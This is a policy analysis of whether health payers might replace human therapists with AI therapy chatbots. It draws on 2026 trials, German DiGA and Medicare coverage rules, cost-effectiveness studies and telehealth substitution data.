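- Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, to ChatGPT or to questionnaires alone. The differences in depression and anxiety Kuta and colleagues found between the groups were not statistically significant.
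- *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* compared an AI app with a digital workbook over six weeks, in 540 American adults.
- So, Sekizawa and colleagues, in *Effect of AI-Based Natural Language Feedback on Engagement and Clinical Outcomes*, tested AI feedback within a self-guided internet course for depression in a three-arm trial.
- Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI-DBT*, gave 45 students a chatbot for practising mindfulness, a general chatbot or a web page. Students kept up their practice in 71% of weeks with the specialised chatbot, 42% with the general one and 53% with the web page. The pilot was too small to establish any clinical benefit.

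Such trials could help a payer choose between two apps, but to decide whether to replace its therapists, it would need a comparison with human therapy. Three trials from 2026 include that comparison.

Limbic, which sells AI therapy, ran the only one of the three trials that compared AI directly with licensed therapists. Each of 227 people with symptoms of depression or anxiety had one CBT session by text. According to Intelligibberish's *AI Outscores Human Therapists on CBT in Randomized Trial* (2026), a blog post about the study, which was published in *Nature Medicine*, Limbic's system delivered CBT better than either the therapists or ordinary language models. This is evidence about technique, and the format favored the software, because a single typed session gives a therapist no time to get to know the patient and removes tone of voice and facial expression.

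Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*, assigned 90 young adults to four weeks of CBT from a chatbot, four weeks from human peer counsellors, or no treatment. The researchers told participants with human counsellors that they were talking to an AI. This makes the comparison of the conversations fair, but it removes the patients' knowledge that somebody is listening, which is much of what they might lose when a chatbot replaces a human. Each group also had only 30 people, which makes the margin of error on a comparison about half a standard deviation either way. That is more than the whole effect of chatbots on depression in the November meta-analysis, so a finding of "no difference" could miss a large difference.

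*AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026) describes a six-arm trial with 263 adults. The trial gave patients written feedback from either a human or an AI and told them, truthfully or falsely, which had written it. This separates the effect of the text from the effect of believing a human wrote it. If patients improve more when they believe a human wrote the feedback, regardless of who did, a payer can obtain that benefit honestly only by paying a human. If the label makes no difference, the case for human feedback has to rest on the quality of the writing or on outcomes other than symptoms. Psychologists reviewed the AI's feedback before patients saw it, so the trial tests a way to save therapists' time more than a way to replace them.

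### Loneliness and shame

Ash's users became less lonely and reported more social interaction. Hull and colleagues suggest that software can help people connect with others, since Ash encourages users to draw on friends and family. The study had no control group, so users may have improved because their depression lifted or because time passed. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites a randomised trial that measured loneliness as well as depression in Chinese students who used a CBT chatbot, and *Structure Matters* (2026) cites a longitudinal randomised trial of the psychosocial effects of chatbot use.

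The choice of comparison matters even more for loneliness than for depression. A chatbot could leave the same person less lonely than an evening alone would, but lonelier than a weekly hour with someone who remembers them. A trial that compares the chatbot with a waiting list can detect only the first effect.

Some people avoid therapy because it involves talking to another human. *Talking to a Human as an Attitudinal Barrier* (Stamatis, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 395 users of Ash, about three quarters of whom had seen a mental health professional before. Users who mentioned shame or stigma as a barrier to therapy rated Ash's helpfulness 0.45 points higher on a five-point scale, and those who had trouble getting an appointment rated it 0.31 points higher. Among users who could compare Ash with their past therapy, those who mentioned shame also rated Ash more favourably in the comparison.

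Surprisingly, shame made a difference only among people who had already been in therapy. This group may include patients who never managed to tell their therapist what was wrong. The survey cannot be used to estimate how common they are, because it reached only users of Ash. Two of the four researchers work for the company that makes Ash. Some users also described what they missed, including human connection and being challenged.

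It is unclear whether avoiding shame is good for patients in the long run. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that, in many schools of therapy, bearing the discomfort of telling another person is part of the treatment. But bearing that discomfort helps only people who attend therapy and stay in it.

### The case for automated care

The shortage of clinicians is the strongest reason to pay for AI therapy. Hong and Emanuel (2025) count at most 356,500 psychiatrists, psychologists and specialised social workers in the United States, or one for every 140 people with a mental health problem. If each of those people had twelve sessions a year, every clinician would have to give about 1,700, or 35 a week for 48 weeks, leaving no time for anyone who needed more. Nearly half of adults with a mental illness receive no care. Those who do wait an average of 48 days and may pay $100 to $200 a session,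 while a chatbot costs around $20 a month or nothing.

Hong and Emanuel add that training more clinicians is too slow to help people who are ill now, since a psychiatrist needs eight years of training after college. They also expect chatbots to be easier to hold to a standard, because a payer can review every transcript. Medicare's quality measures for psychotherapy, by contrast, mostly count visits. They see chatbots as a complement to therapists and think replacement is unlikely.

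For people with no therapist, a waiting list is the right comparison. The Therabot trial lasted eight weeks, about the average wait for care in the United States, and its users with depression improved by nearly 4 points more than people who waited. Cost also matters, as Ash users who mentioned cost or insurance as a barrier held 70% more sessions than others, though they did not rate the software as more helpful.

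This argument supports paying for AI therapy in addition to the therapists a payer already funds, but it does not support cutting therapists' fees or ending courses of therapy early.

### Patients the trials leave out

The evidence is weakest for the people who may need human care most. *When can AI psychotherapy be considered comparable to human psychotherapy?* notes that most chatbot studies cover mild to moderate depression and anxiety, and often exclude people with severe or high-risk conditions. Yet in internet therapy, a human guide made the most difference for people with the most severe depression.

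The Ash study included many people with serious symptoms, but it excluded anyone with active suicidal thoughts or a psychotic disorder. Its software flagged 76 of 7,493 sessions for a possible crisis, and clinicians agreed with every flag. They also checked 1,200 sessions at random and found no missed crises. Finding none in 1,200 is still compatible with a miss rate of about 0.25%, or about 19 sessions across the study. A separate audit of 20,000 conversations, which Hull and colleagues cite, found no failures in those about suicide, so the true rate is probably lower. These results are encouraging for the people who took part, but the software can detect a crisis only in what a user writes or says to it. If someone gets worse and stops opening the app, there is no session to flag, whereas a therapist will usually notice a missed appointment.

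Trials of four to eight weeks also cannot measure a relationship that takes a year to form. The Ash study lasted long enough, and many participants said after the treatment period that they thought of the chatbot when they were distressed. But two thirds of them had stopped using it by the second half of the year, and the study does not show whether they missed it.

None of these trials took patients who were settled with a therapist and moved some of them to a chatbot, although this is the substitution a payer looking for savings would make. The results may not carry over to such patients, who would lose someone they know and who, unlike the trial participants, did not answer an advertisement for an app. A payer could test the change by randomly assigning willing patients either to stay with their therapist or to switch, with the right to go back. To rule out a loss of one PHQ-9 point, it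 would need about 560 patients in each group. It would also have to ask them about trust and loneliness for at least a year.

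## Coverage decisions on computerised therapy and digital therapeutics

Payers were deciding whether to fund automated therapy long before generative AI. In England, NICE first recommended a computerised course of CBT in 2006. Germany has required its statutory health insurers to pay for approved health apps since 2020, and Medicare introduced billing codes for mental health software in 2025. The software mostly supplemented human care, and there is little sign that it replaced therapists. Insurers have often been reluctant to pay for it.

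This is evidence against the simple view that payers promote software because it costs less than human care. The most likely explanation is that a program increases a payer's spending unless it reduces other care, and most of these decisions placed it alongside other care. Many patients also stopped using the programs after a session or two.

### England: Beating the Blues

Beating the Blues teaches CBT online. The patient watches a 15-minute video, then works through eight sessions of about 50 minutes each, with homework in between and no contact with a clinician. The argument for such programs was a shortage of therapists. That shortage was the stated reason for an early trial, *Cost-effectiveness of computerised cognitive-behavioural therapy for anxiety and depression in primary care*, which compared computer-delivered CBT with usual care in 274 people.

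NICE's 2006 appraisal gave the program cautious support and asked for an independent evaluation as a priority. In 2009, before that evaluation had produced results, a NICE guideline endorsed computerised CBT more generally for mild to moderate depression. Duarte, Walker and colleagues (2016) point out in *Cost-effectiveness of computerised cognitive behavioural therapy for the treatment of depression* that much of the guideline's clinical and cost-per-QALY evidence came from trials led by the programs' developers. A later review, *Meta-review of the effectiveness of computerised CBT in treating depression*, still found only limited evidence that the programs worked.

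The independent evaluation was the REEACT trial, which Gilbody, Littlewood and colleagues (2015) describe in *Computerised cognitive behaviour therapy (cCBT) as treatment for depression in primary care*. Between 2009 and 2011 the researchers recruited 691 adults from 83 general practices, all with a PHQ-9 score of at least 10. Everyone kept their usual GP care, which could include antidepressants, counselling or a referral for therapy. One group was also offered Beating the Blues, and another MoodGYM, a free program from the Australian National University. Technicians telephoned both groups weekly to encourage them and sort out computer problems.

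| | Usual GP care | With Beating the Blues | With MoodGYM |
|---|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 239 | 210 | 242 |
| Median sessions completed | – | 2 of 8 | 1 of 6 |
| PHQ-9 still 10 or more at 4 months | 44% | 50% | 49% |
| At 12 months | 40% | 35% | 30% |
| At 24 months | 39% | 42% | 34% |
| Average health care cost over two years | £1,121 | £1,186 | £1,098 |
| Average QALYs over two years | 1.389 | 1.333 | 1.356 |

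Neither Beating the Blues nor MoodGYM improved on usual care at four months, the trial's main comparison. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the odds of still being depressed were 1.19 times as high with Beating the Blues as with usual care (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.88), so a small benefit remains possible. MoodGYM did better than usual care at 12 months, but the difference had faded by 24 months.

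About four in five people logged in at least once. Of those who started, 18% finished Beating the Blues and 16% finished MoodGYM. Patients answered an average of about three support calls each. Gilbody and colleagues attribute the poor result mainly to this low use rather than to the treatment itself. Their explanation is plausible but hard to prove, because the people who finish a course may be those who would have recovered anyway. It also matters less to a payer than to a researcher, because a payer that buys licences also pays for people who give up.

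Usual care was a demanding comparison because patients receiving it improved so much. Their PHQ-9 scores fell by about 7 points in four months, more than the 5 points that count as success under ACCESS. Most were taking medication for depression. In the usual-care group, 19% also said they had used computerised CBT on their own initiative or on someone's recommendation, which would have narrowed the gap between the groups a little.

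### A verdict that depended on the questionnaire

Duarte and colleagues calculated whether the programs were worth their cost to the NHS. After adjustment, Beating the Blues cost more than usual care alone and yielded fewer QALYs. MoodGYM cost slightly less but also yielded slightly fewer QALYs, saving £6,933 for each QALY lost. At a threshold of £20,000 per QALY, that saving is too small to justify the loss, so usual care was the better choice.

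This verdict was far from certain. At that threshold, using the EQ-5D, usual care had a 55% chance of being the most cost-effective option, compared with 42% for MoodGYM and 4% for Beating the Blues. When Duarte and colleagues instead used the SF-6D, which also covers social functioning and vitality, MoodGYM yielded 0.006 more QALYs than usual care and still cost less. Its chance of being the most cost-effective option rose to 76%. Changing only the questionnaire therefore reversed the recommendation.

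An American trial had a more favourable result. *Cost-Effectiveness of Computer-Assisted Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression Among Adults* found that adding computer-assisted CBT to usual treatment cost $37,295 per QALY, with follow-up to six months after treatment. American analysts commonly use a threshold of $50,000 to $100,000. The amount of human help may explain some of the variation between trials. Gilbody and colleagues warn that their findings do not apply to programs with much more guidance, and Brabyn, Araya and colleagues later tested the value of telephone support in *The second Randomised Evaluation of the Effectiveness, cost-effectiveness and Acceptability*. Karyotaki and colleagues analysed pooled trials and found that guidance slightly improved short-term results.

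### Did the programs displace anyone?

REEACT tested software as an addition to care and also recorded patients' use of other care. Patients in all three groups saw their GP seven or eight times in the first year, so the programs did not replace those visits.

The figures for therapy are less clear. In the usual-care group, 13% of patients used the NHS's talking therapy services, compared with 5% of those offered Beating the Blues and 7% of those offered MoodGYM. Some GPs may have felt that a patient with a program no longer needed a referral. But total contacts with talking therapy services, counsellors and psychologists show no clear pattern, averaging 1.0 per patient with Beating the Blues, 0.8 with usual care and 0.5 with MoodGYM. Many talking therapy services also offered computerised CBT, so a referral did not always lead to a therapist. Gilbody and colleagues conclude that the groups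 used mental health services to a similar extent.

NICE has since been more cautious. In 2023 it recommended early NHS use of several digital therapies for depression and anxiety disorders while researchers collected more evidence. These therapies include support from a clinician or therapist, so they are closer to the supported app in the earlier QALY example than to standalone software.

### Germany: payment before proof

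German law makes it much easier for software to gain initial coverage. An app that treats or helps to manage an illness can become a digital health application (DiGA, in its German abbreviation). Patients get one on prescription from a doctor or psychotherapist, or by applying to their insurer. The law describes these apps as a supplement to treatment by professionals.

The process has three steps:

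1. The manufacturer applies to the Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices, which has three months to check data protection, technical quality, ease of use and evidence of benefit.
2. A lower-risk app without proof of benefit can join the list provisionally. The manufacturer then has 12 months to supply the proof, or 24 at most. Insurers must pay for the app in the meantime.
3. The manufacturer sets its own price for the first year. From the 13th month a negotiated price applies, but the negotiations often finish later, and the manufacturer then has to refund the difference.

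Benefit can mean better health or an improvement in care that matters to patients, so an app could qualify without reducing symptoms. But every group of apps for which Germany has published a price cap relied on medical benefit.

The GKV-Spitzenverband (2026), the national association of statutory health insurers, reports the results to parliament each year. By the end of 2025 the regulator had listed 74 apps, but only 14 had a proven benefit when they were listed. Of the 60 listed provisionally, 34 later gained a permanent place, 10 were still listed provisionally and 16 had left the list without proof of benefit. Patients had activated apps about 1.6 million times since 2020, at a cost of about €400 million. In 2025 they did so about 690,000 times, at a cost of more than €170 million.

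For the 40 apps with a negotiated price, the average price insurers paid for a course, usually 90 days, fell by 59%, from €552 before negotiation to €227 after it. A manufacturer that sold 10,000 courses in its first year at €552 would take in €5.52 million, which is €3.25 million more than at the negotiated price. It would keep all of that money even if the app's benefit were never proven, because manufacturers have to refund only what they overcharged from the 13th month onwards.

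Some manufacturers cannot pay the refund. Nine had reported insolvency by the end of 2025, and more than €25 million in refunds for delisted apps was at risk. The regulator removed one migraine app, sinCephalea, after 24 months because it had not shown a benefit, but a court ordered it back onto the list during a legal challenge. Insurers therefore kept paying €690 a course, for more than three years in total. The manufacturer entered insolvency proceedings in February 2025, and the insurers expect to lose over €10 million.

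German legislators, not insurers, introduced this scheme to bring apps into care quickly, and the insurers bear the cost. The insurers want the government to abolish provisional listing and apply negotiated prices from the first day. In its *Stellungnahme zum DiGA-Bericht des GKV-Spitzenverbandes 2025* (2026), the medical technology association BVMed, which represents manufacturers, argues that costs mean little in isolation because the apps are part of complex courses of care. If an app prevented a hospital stay, for example, a report on app spending would not show it.

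### Who uses the German apps

Mental illness accounts for 35 of the apps, more than any other field, but only 27% of use since 2020. Much of the recent growth comes from one obesity app, which had 306,700 of the 694,928 activations in 2025 (44%), according to its manufacturer, Oviva (*Neuer GKV-Bericht*, 2026). The rise in German app use is therefore weak evidence about whether software is replacing therapists. Billing records for apps can't settle the question either unless they are linked to records of therapy sessions.

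The GKV-Spitzenverband describes one way that apps may weaken a patient's relationship with their own doctor. Some manufacturers work with telemedicine companies that offer a "prescription service". The patient fills in a short questionnaire, then has a video appointment with whichever doctor is available, who certifies that the patient has the condition. The insurers complain that this leaves out the patient's own doctor, who is better placed to judge whether the app is suitable and to check on progress. The insurers have a financial interest in fewer prescriptions, but their complaint is reasonable, because a doctor who has known a patient for years may realise that the request for a depression app followed a bereavement.

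From 2026, at least 20% of the payment for an app in Germany must depend on how well it works, according to a separate statement from the GKV-Spitzenverband. That is about €45 per course at the average negotiated price. Under draft rules, manufacturers would report how long and how often people use the app, how satisfied they are with its quality, and how they rate their own health. These measures would reward apps that people keep using, which is an improvement on paying for licences that nobody opens, but they would not show whether users had wanted a therapist or had stopped seeing one.

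Insurers and manufacturers both oppose the change as bureaucratic. The timing is also poor, because contracts must include the performance element from January 2026 but the first data are not due until April 2027. A draft law would amend the rules again, and the GKV-Spitzenverband (2026) submitted comments on it in May.

### Medicare: software under a clinician

Medicare took almost the opposite approach. Its billing codes for "digital mental health treatment devices" require a clinician and apply only to software that the FDA has cleared or authorised to treat a mental health condition. G0552 covers supplying the device and showing the patient how to use it. G0553 and G0554 cover the time a clinician spends managing the treatment each month, in blocks of 20 minutes.

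CMS's *Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule Summary* (2025) sets out the conditions for billing Medicare for these software devices. The clinician must already be treating the patient under a plan of care, the device must add to that treatment, and the clinician must bear the cost of the device before billing for it. In 2026 CMS extended the codes to devices for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). It declined to include devices for gastrointestinal conditions or fibromyalgia, according to Sidley's *CMS Finalizes Key Medicare Reimbursement Policies for Telehealth* (2025).

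Medicare has national prices for the two management codes, but it leaves the price for G0552, the device code, to the regional contractors that process its claims, so the payment for a device is uncertain. If a practice buys a device for $280 and the contractor pays a hypothetical $200, the practice loses $80 on each patient. CMS may consider a national price later, according to the American Telemedicine Association's *DTx Commercialization and Reimbursement*. It is unclear how many clinicians use the codes.

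These rules do more to keep a clinician involved than to protect the time the clinician spends with each patient. They set no minimum number of therapy sessions, so a therapist could prescribe the software and see the patient monthly instead of weekly. However, a therapist paid fee-for-service would lose income by doing so unless other patients filled the empty hours.

Medicare's wider fee schedule also favours human time. In 2026 CMS cut its valuation of the work in most services by 2.5%, on the grounds that doctors had become more efficient at them. It exempted services it pays for by time, such as psychotherapy. This follows the logic of Baumol's two sectors. CMS has also been raising its valuation of psychotherapy over a four-year period ending in 2027.

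CMS's *Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule* (2026) listed no change to the device codes. Ruder (2026) reports in *CMS’ final 2027 physician fee schedule* that the final rule raises payment for collaborative care and extends the higher valuation of timed services to cover help with smoking and substance use. Therapists may not feel much better off, because average payment rates for most physicians will fall by 2.31%, according to KFF's *Medicare Physician Payments* (2026).

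CMS also tried to require more human involvement in remote monitoring, in which a device sends a patient's readings to a clinic. It proposed to pay only when the clinic's own staff, not a contractor, do the monitoring. After protests from the virtual care industry, CMS put off the change until 2029, according to Vaidya (2026) in *CMS postpones RPM payment halt for 2 years*. The same proposals would have lowered the value of monitoring services because the devices may now cost less than CMS had assumed.

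CMS has not decided how to pay for software more generally. It has asked for advice on paying for algorithms and AI. Its method for estimating a practice's costs handles these badly. The government's 2027 proposals for hospital outpatient departments include payment for "software as a medical service", according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026).

### Pear Therapeutics and the private insurers

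In the United States, Pear Therapeutics filed for bankruptcy in April 2023, even though its program reSET, for people with substance use disorders, had FDA authorisation. The Medicaid programmes of Massachusetts and Florida also covered reSET for use alongside in-person therapy.

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences volume attributes the failure of several digital mental health companies in 2022 and 2023 partly to a lack of insurance payment. In a 2022 survey, only 14% of decision-makers at American health plans said they covered digital therapeutics for behavioural health. A manufacturer could therefore gain the backing of a regulator and two states while most of its potential patients had no cover.

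Insurers may have been short-sighted, especially if they expected members to leave before any savings arrived. They may also have been right to doubt the products. For example, a British insurer that refused to pay for Beating the Blues in 2006, after reading the developers' trials, would have looked sensible by 2015.

### The Peterson institute's $280

The best case for coverage came from PHTI's *Virtual Solutions for Depression and Anxiety* (2025), published two years after Pear's collapse. It reviewed 130 articles on 15 products and estimated how each type of product would affect health spending by employer-based and other commercial insurers over one year.

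| Type of product | Assumed price | Net change in spending per million members |
|---|---|---|
| Self-guided program | $2 per member per month | –$3.6 million |
| Prescription software | $280 per course | –$8.7 million |
| Software combined with therapists | $6 per member per month, plus about $792 a year for each active user's therapy | +$25.2 million |

The $280 is a price, while the savings are PHTI's estimate of how much less people will spend on other health care if their depression or anxiety improves. That estimate is uncertain because most studies followed patients for only 6 to 12 weeks.

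Insurers pay for self-guided programs for every member, whether or not the member uses them. At $2 per member per month, a program costs an insurer with a million members $24 million a year. If fewer than about 9% of members use the program, it costs more per user than the $280 prescription.

The combined services, the only category that includes therapists, are also the only category that raises spending, so an insurer that looked only at its one-year budget would choose software without therapists. PHTI judges the combined services' clinical results to be larger, though the evidence is weaker. Among people new to therapy, their users' PHQ-9 scores fell by an average of 7.7 points. Scores fell by 6.9 points in self-guided programs, 3.9 points more than in control groups. PHTI would support wider use of the combined services if they were cheaper.

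PHTI recommends self-guided programs for people who are not otherwise getting therapy, which extends care without replacing human therapy. For prescription software, however, it also describes a use that would replace some human care. It says insurers could save more if they used the software to reduce the frequency or duration of therapy sessions.

### Why payers were slow

A payer's net saving from giving one patient a program is

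*nf* + *h* − *p*

where *n* is the number of therapy sessions the patient no longer has, *f* is the payer's fee for a session, *h* is the saving on other health care, and *p* is the price of the program. PHTI's main estimate for prescription software depends on *h*. Suppose a session costs $120, as in the opening example, and the program costs $280. If *n* is zero, the payer loses money unless other health care falls by more than $280. If the program replaces three sessions, the payer is $80 ahead even with no other savings.

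Most coverage rules have kept *n* low. Medicare's codes require a clinician, German law treats the apps as a supplement, and REEACT added programs to usual care. The savings on other care were speculative, and the price was often high because manufacturers charged much as drug companies do. A payer that cared only about money would therefore hesitate, and many payers did. Their slowness is good evidence that payers do not buy software merely because it is software, but much weaker evidence about what they would do if the rules let them use it instead of therapists.

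### Whether generative AI changes the calculation

At the lower price of $20 a month, three months with a chatbot cost $60, so one avoided $120 session would pay for two patients. This also makes it easier to justify a chatbot that doesn't replace any therapy, since it needs to save only $60 per patient on other care. But each avoided session still saves $120, so a payer that has bought the chatbot for good reasons can always save more by cutting therapy.

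Price alone may matter less than it seems, because cheap therapy software is not new. MoodGYM was free, and the typical patient in REEACT completed one session of it. Generative AI differs from earlier software more in what it can do and how long people use it than in price, as the Therabot and Ash studies suggest. Those studies probably overstate its advantage, because people who volunteer to try an AI therapist are likely to be more motivated than patients whose GP suggests a website. Even so, a program that holds a conversation and keeps patients coming back could plausibly replace more sessions with a therapist than a course of fixed lessons did.

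Lower running costs also do not guarantee a lower price for the payer. Germany caps what insurers pay for some widely used apps before a price is negotiated, but it exempts apps whose main function relies on AI. A manufacturer could build such an app cheaply, charge as much as it liked in the first year and keep the difference.

The evidence payers require will also matter. Daniel Barron, a contributor to the American Academy volume, proposes a "digital formulary", a list that matches each AI tool to a specific clinical job. Payment would depend on evidence that the tool does the job better or more efficiently than standard care, with acceptable risks. This would have kept many weak products off the German list. But if the job is "deliver a course of CBT", a cheap chatbot could easily meet that standard, and the therapist's knowledge of the patient would count only if the job description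 included it.

Insurers can also benefit from substitution without covering automated care. If the woman with depression pays $20 a month for a chatbot and stops seeing her therapist, her insurer saves $120 for every session she misses. The change will appear in its accounts only as a fall in demand for therapy. An insurer that makes therapists hard to find encourages this substitution, whether it means to or not. Its refusal to cover AI therapy therefore does not show that its members still have human care.

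## What telehealth coverage shows about substitution

Telehealth is care by telephone or video. American payers have covered it on a large scale since the pandemic began in 2020, and researchers can use their billing records to estimate how many in-person visits it replaced. That makes it a useful precedent for automated care, but telehealth changes only how patients and therapists talk to each other, and payers still pay for the therapist's time.

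Patients seem to lose little of their relationship with the therapist when therapy moves to telehealth. *Telehealth Versus Face-to-face Psychotherapy for Less Common Mental Health Conditions*, a review of randomised trials, cites evidence that patients in individual therapy report the same satisfaction and therapeutic alliance by telehealth as face to face. Most of the reluctance to use telehealth comes from clinicians. A payer can therefore replace many office visits with video visits without much loss to patients, but this evidence doesn't show what would happen if the payer replaced the therapist.

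### Equal fees and a rule that Congress keeps postponing

Payment parity means paying the same fee for a remote visit as for one in person. Some American states require private insurers to do this. Medicare does much the same for patients at home. Since January 2024 it has paid for their telehealth at its "non-facility" rate, according to CMS's *Telehealth FAQ Calendar Year 2026* (2025). This is the rate for visits to a clinician's own office, and it includes an allowance for rent and staff.

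The fee affects whether a clinic prefers video or in-person sessions. In the earlier clinic example, a session costs $80 to deliver and the insurer pays $110. Suppose a video session costs only $70 because it needs no room. If the insurer pays the same fee for both, the clinic makes $40 on video and $30 in person. If the insurer pays only 80% of the fee for video, the clinic makes $18 on video and would rather see patients in the office. Federally funded health centres face a similar gap. Medicare pays them their full rate for remote mental health visits but a lower rate of about $98 for other remote visits, according to CHCANYS's *Medicare Telehealth Flexibilities Extended Through 2027*, a notice from New York's association of health centres.

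Congress has also tried to limit remote care directly. In 2020 it permanently allowed people on Medicare to receive mental health care at home by telehealth, but only if they had seen the clinician in person in the six months before the first remote visit. CMS also required an in-person visit at least every 12 months afterward. If the clinician is unavailable, a colleague of the same specialty in the same practice can stand in. Patient and clinician can also skip a later in-person visit if they agree it would be too burdensome and record the decision, as the Center for Connected Health Policy (2025) explains.

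As of December 2026, the in-person rule is not in force. Congress has delayed it several times, once until January 2025. The previous delay expired on 30 January 2026, and Congress soon renewed it retroactively, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Rural Health's *Medicare Telehealth Waivers Extended Through 2027*. The rule will now apply from 1 January 2028 unless Congress acts again. When CMS expected the rule to start in January 2026, it planned to exempt existing remote patients from the first in-person visit and require only the yearly one.

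Most first remote mental health visits in Medicare would have broken the rule requiring a recent in-person visit. *In-Person Visits Before Initiation of Telemedicine for Mental Illness* (Mehrotra, Busch and colleagues, 2024) examined the first remote visit between each patient and clinician. In 2022, only 18.4% of these patients had seen that clinician in person during the previous six months. Counting visits to colleagues of the same specialty in the same practice raised the figure to 22.3%. Among patients who lived at least 60 miles from the clinician, it was 11.3%.

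From 2028, a therapist would have to meet a new patient in person before treating them by video. An organisation in Medicare's ACCESS model could treat the same patient with an AI voice agent without meeting them in person, because ACCESS does not require any specific type of encounter. The in-person rule is meant to safeguard the quality of care, but because it requires physical presence and not just human contact, it could make software easier to get than a human therapist for someone with no clinic nearby.

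### Convenient care and new demand

The best-known estimate of how much telehealth replaces comes from care for physical illness. In *Direct-To-Consumer Telehealth May Increase Access To Care But Does Not Decrease Spending* (2017), Ashwood, Mehrotra and colleagues used insurance claims from 2011 to 2013 for more than 300,000 commercially insured patients to study respiratory illnesses such as colds and sinus infections, for which patients could call a doctor by telephone or video. About 12% of the calls replaced a visit to another provider, and the other 88% were additional care. Spending on these illnesses rose by $45 a year for each person who used the service.

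Spending rose even though a telehealth call cost about half as much as an office visit and 95% less than an emergency department visit, according to MeriTalk's *New RAND study finds telehealth unlikely to decrease health spending*. "If you give consumers a convenient alternative, they will take advantage of it," Ashwood told Healthcare Dive.

Whether a cheap service saves money depends on how much of its use replaces something dearer. Let *c* be its price, *f* the price of the visit it might replace, and *s* the share of its use that does replace one. Each use changes the payer's spending by

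*c* − *sf*

so the payer saves only if *s* is greater than *c*/*f*. The prices below are invented, but the first two rows follow the ratios that MeriTalk gives.

| Service and what it replaces | *c* | *f* | Share needed to break even | Change in spending per use if 12% replaces other care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to a doctor, office visit | $50 | $100 | 50% | +$38 |
| Call to a doctor, emergency visit | $50 | $1,000 | 5% | –$70 |
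| Automated therapy session, therapist | $10 | $120 | 8% | –$4.40 |
| Automated session at parity, therapist | $120 | $120 | 100% | +$105.60 |

If 12% of telehealth calls replaced other visits, the calls would save money only if more than a third of those visits had been to an emergency department. Automated therapy can save the payer money much more easily. At $10 a session, it does so if one session in eleven replaces a session with a therapist, even if the other ten are new use.

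Members can also lose a lot of human care even when only a small share of chatbot sessions replace it. Suppose an insurer's members have 100,000 sessions with therapists each year and then start to have 500,000 a year with a chatbot. If 12% of the chatbot sessions replace a session with a therapist, members lose 60,000 human sessions, more than half of what they had. The insurer could still truthfully say that most of the chatbot sessions are new care. The share that replace therapy might well fall as chatbot use grows, but a payer that wants to know whether members are losing human care should count therapy sessions as well as chatbot sessions.

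### Mental health care since 2020

At least in Medicare, remote mental health visits replaced far more in-person care than remote visits did in Ashwood's study. In *Telehealth vs In-Person Outpatient Mental Health Service Use and Spending*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026) followed 9.5 million people in Original Medicare from 2019 to 2023. Telehealth rose from 2.1% of outpatient mental health claims before the pandemic to 42.9% from 2021 onwards, while total claims rose by only 4%. Per 100,000 people, in-person claims fell by about 3,480 a month and remote claims rose by about 3,840, so roughly nine in ten of the added remote visits replaced in-person ones.

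People with employer insurance responded differently. Cantor, McBain and colleagues (2023) studied about 7 million of them in *Telehealth and In-Person Mental Health Service Utilization and Spending, 2019 to 2022*. By August 2022, in-person visits had recovered to 79.9% of their pre-pandemic level, but total visits were 38.8% higher than before the pandemic. On those figures, only about a third of the added remote visits replaced in-person ones.

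Both comparisons are rough because the pandemic changed many other things. If it made more people anxious or depressed, some of the extra visits would have happened anyway. If patients stayed away from clinics for fear of infection, in-person care did not fall only because of telehealth. *Association Between Telemedicine Use in Nonmetropolitan Counties and Quality of Care* (Wang, Huskamp and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by following Medicare patients with serious mental illness from 2010 to 2018, before the pandemic. In the rural counties that came to use telehealth most, remote visits rose by about 0.96 per patient and in-person visits fell by 0.82.

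| Study | Patients | Period | Share of remote visits that replaced others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashwood and colleagues | Commercially insured, respiratory illness | 2011–13 | 12% |
| Wang and colleagues | Rural Medicare, serious mental illness | 2010–18 | about 85% |
| Cantor and colleagues | Employer insurance, mental health | 2019–22 | about 33% |
| McBain and colleagues | Medicare, mental health | 2019–23 | about 90% |

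The last three shares were calculated by dividing the fall in in-person visits by the rise in remote ones, which is cruder than Ashwood's method. Still, the gap between 12% and 90% is too large for method alone to explain. Someone with a cold can call a doctor or wait to get better. A person in therapy has a series of appointments with one clinician, and a video session usually replaces an in-person one.

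The supply of clinicians also limits new use. *The volume of outpatient office visits did not increase* found that total visits stayed level or fell slightly in the groups that used telehealth more. One likely reason is that most clinicians work fixed schedules, so offering video visits does not give them more time to see patients. In the years McBain and colleagues studied, Medicare also did not pay for licensed counsellors or family therapists, which may partly explain why total visits grew so much less among people on Medicare than among people with employer insurance.

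Payers did not save money in either group. Spending per person in the employer plans rose by 53.7%, more than the number of visits did. McBain and colleagues report that Medicare spending rose by 11%, but their monthly figures show an increase from $71,109 to $87,792 per 10,000 people, which is 23%. Medicare's spending on in-person care rose even though in-person visits fell by 39%, so remote visits cannot explain the whole increase.

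### Outcomes and staying with the same clinician

Remote care seems to help patients stay in treatment. In *Use of Telemedicine and Quality of Care Among Medicare Enrollees*, Wilcock, Huskamp and colleagues (2023) studied 120,050 people with schizophrenia or bipolar I disorder during the first year of the pandemic. They compared practices that held at least 90% of visits remotely with similar practices that held fewer than half remotely, and adjusted for the changes expected in an ordinary year.

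Patients of the mostly remote practices had about two more visits a year, an increase of 13%. They were also 9% less likely to switch practices. Three quarters of the practices had only one clinician, so staying with the practice often meant staying with the same clinician.

The extra visits brought no measurable gain in health. Patients filled their prescriptions no more regularly, and the study found no clear difference in deaths. Hospital stays and emergency visits for mental illness were 11% higher at the mostly remote practices, or about three more per 100 patients. Wilcock and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have spotted more crises, but worse care could also explain the difference. Billing records do not include patients' symptoms or whether they felt that their therapist knew them.

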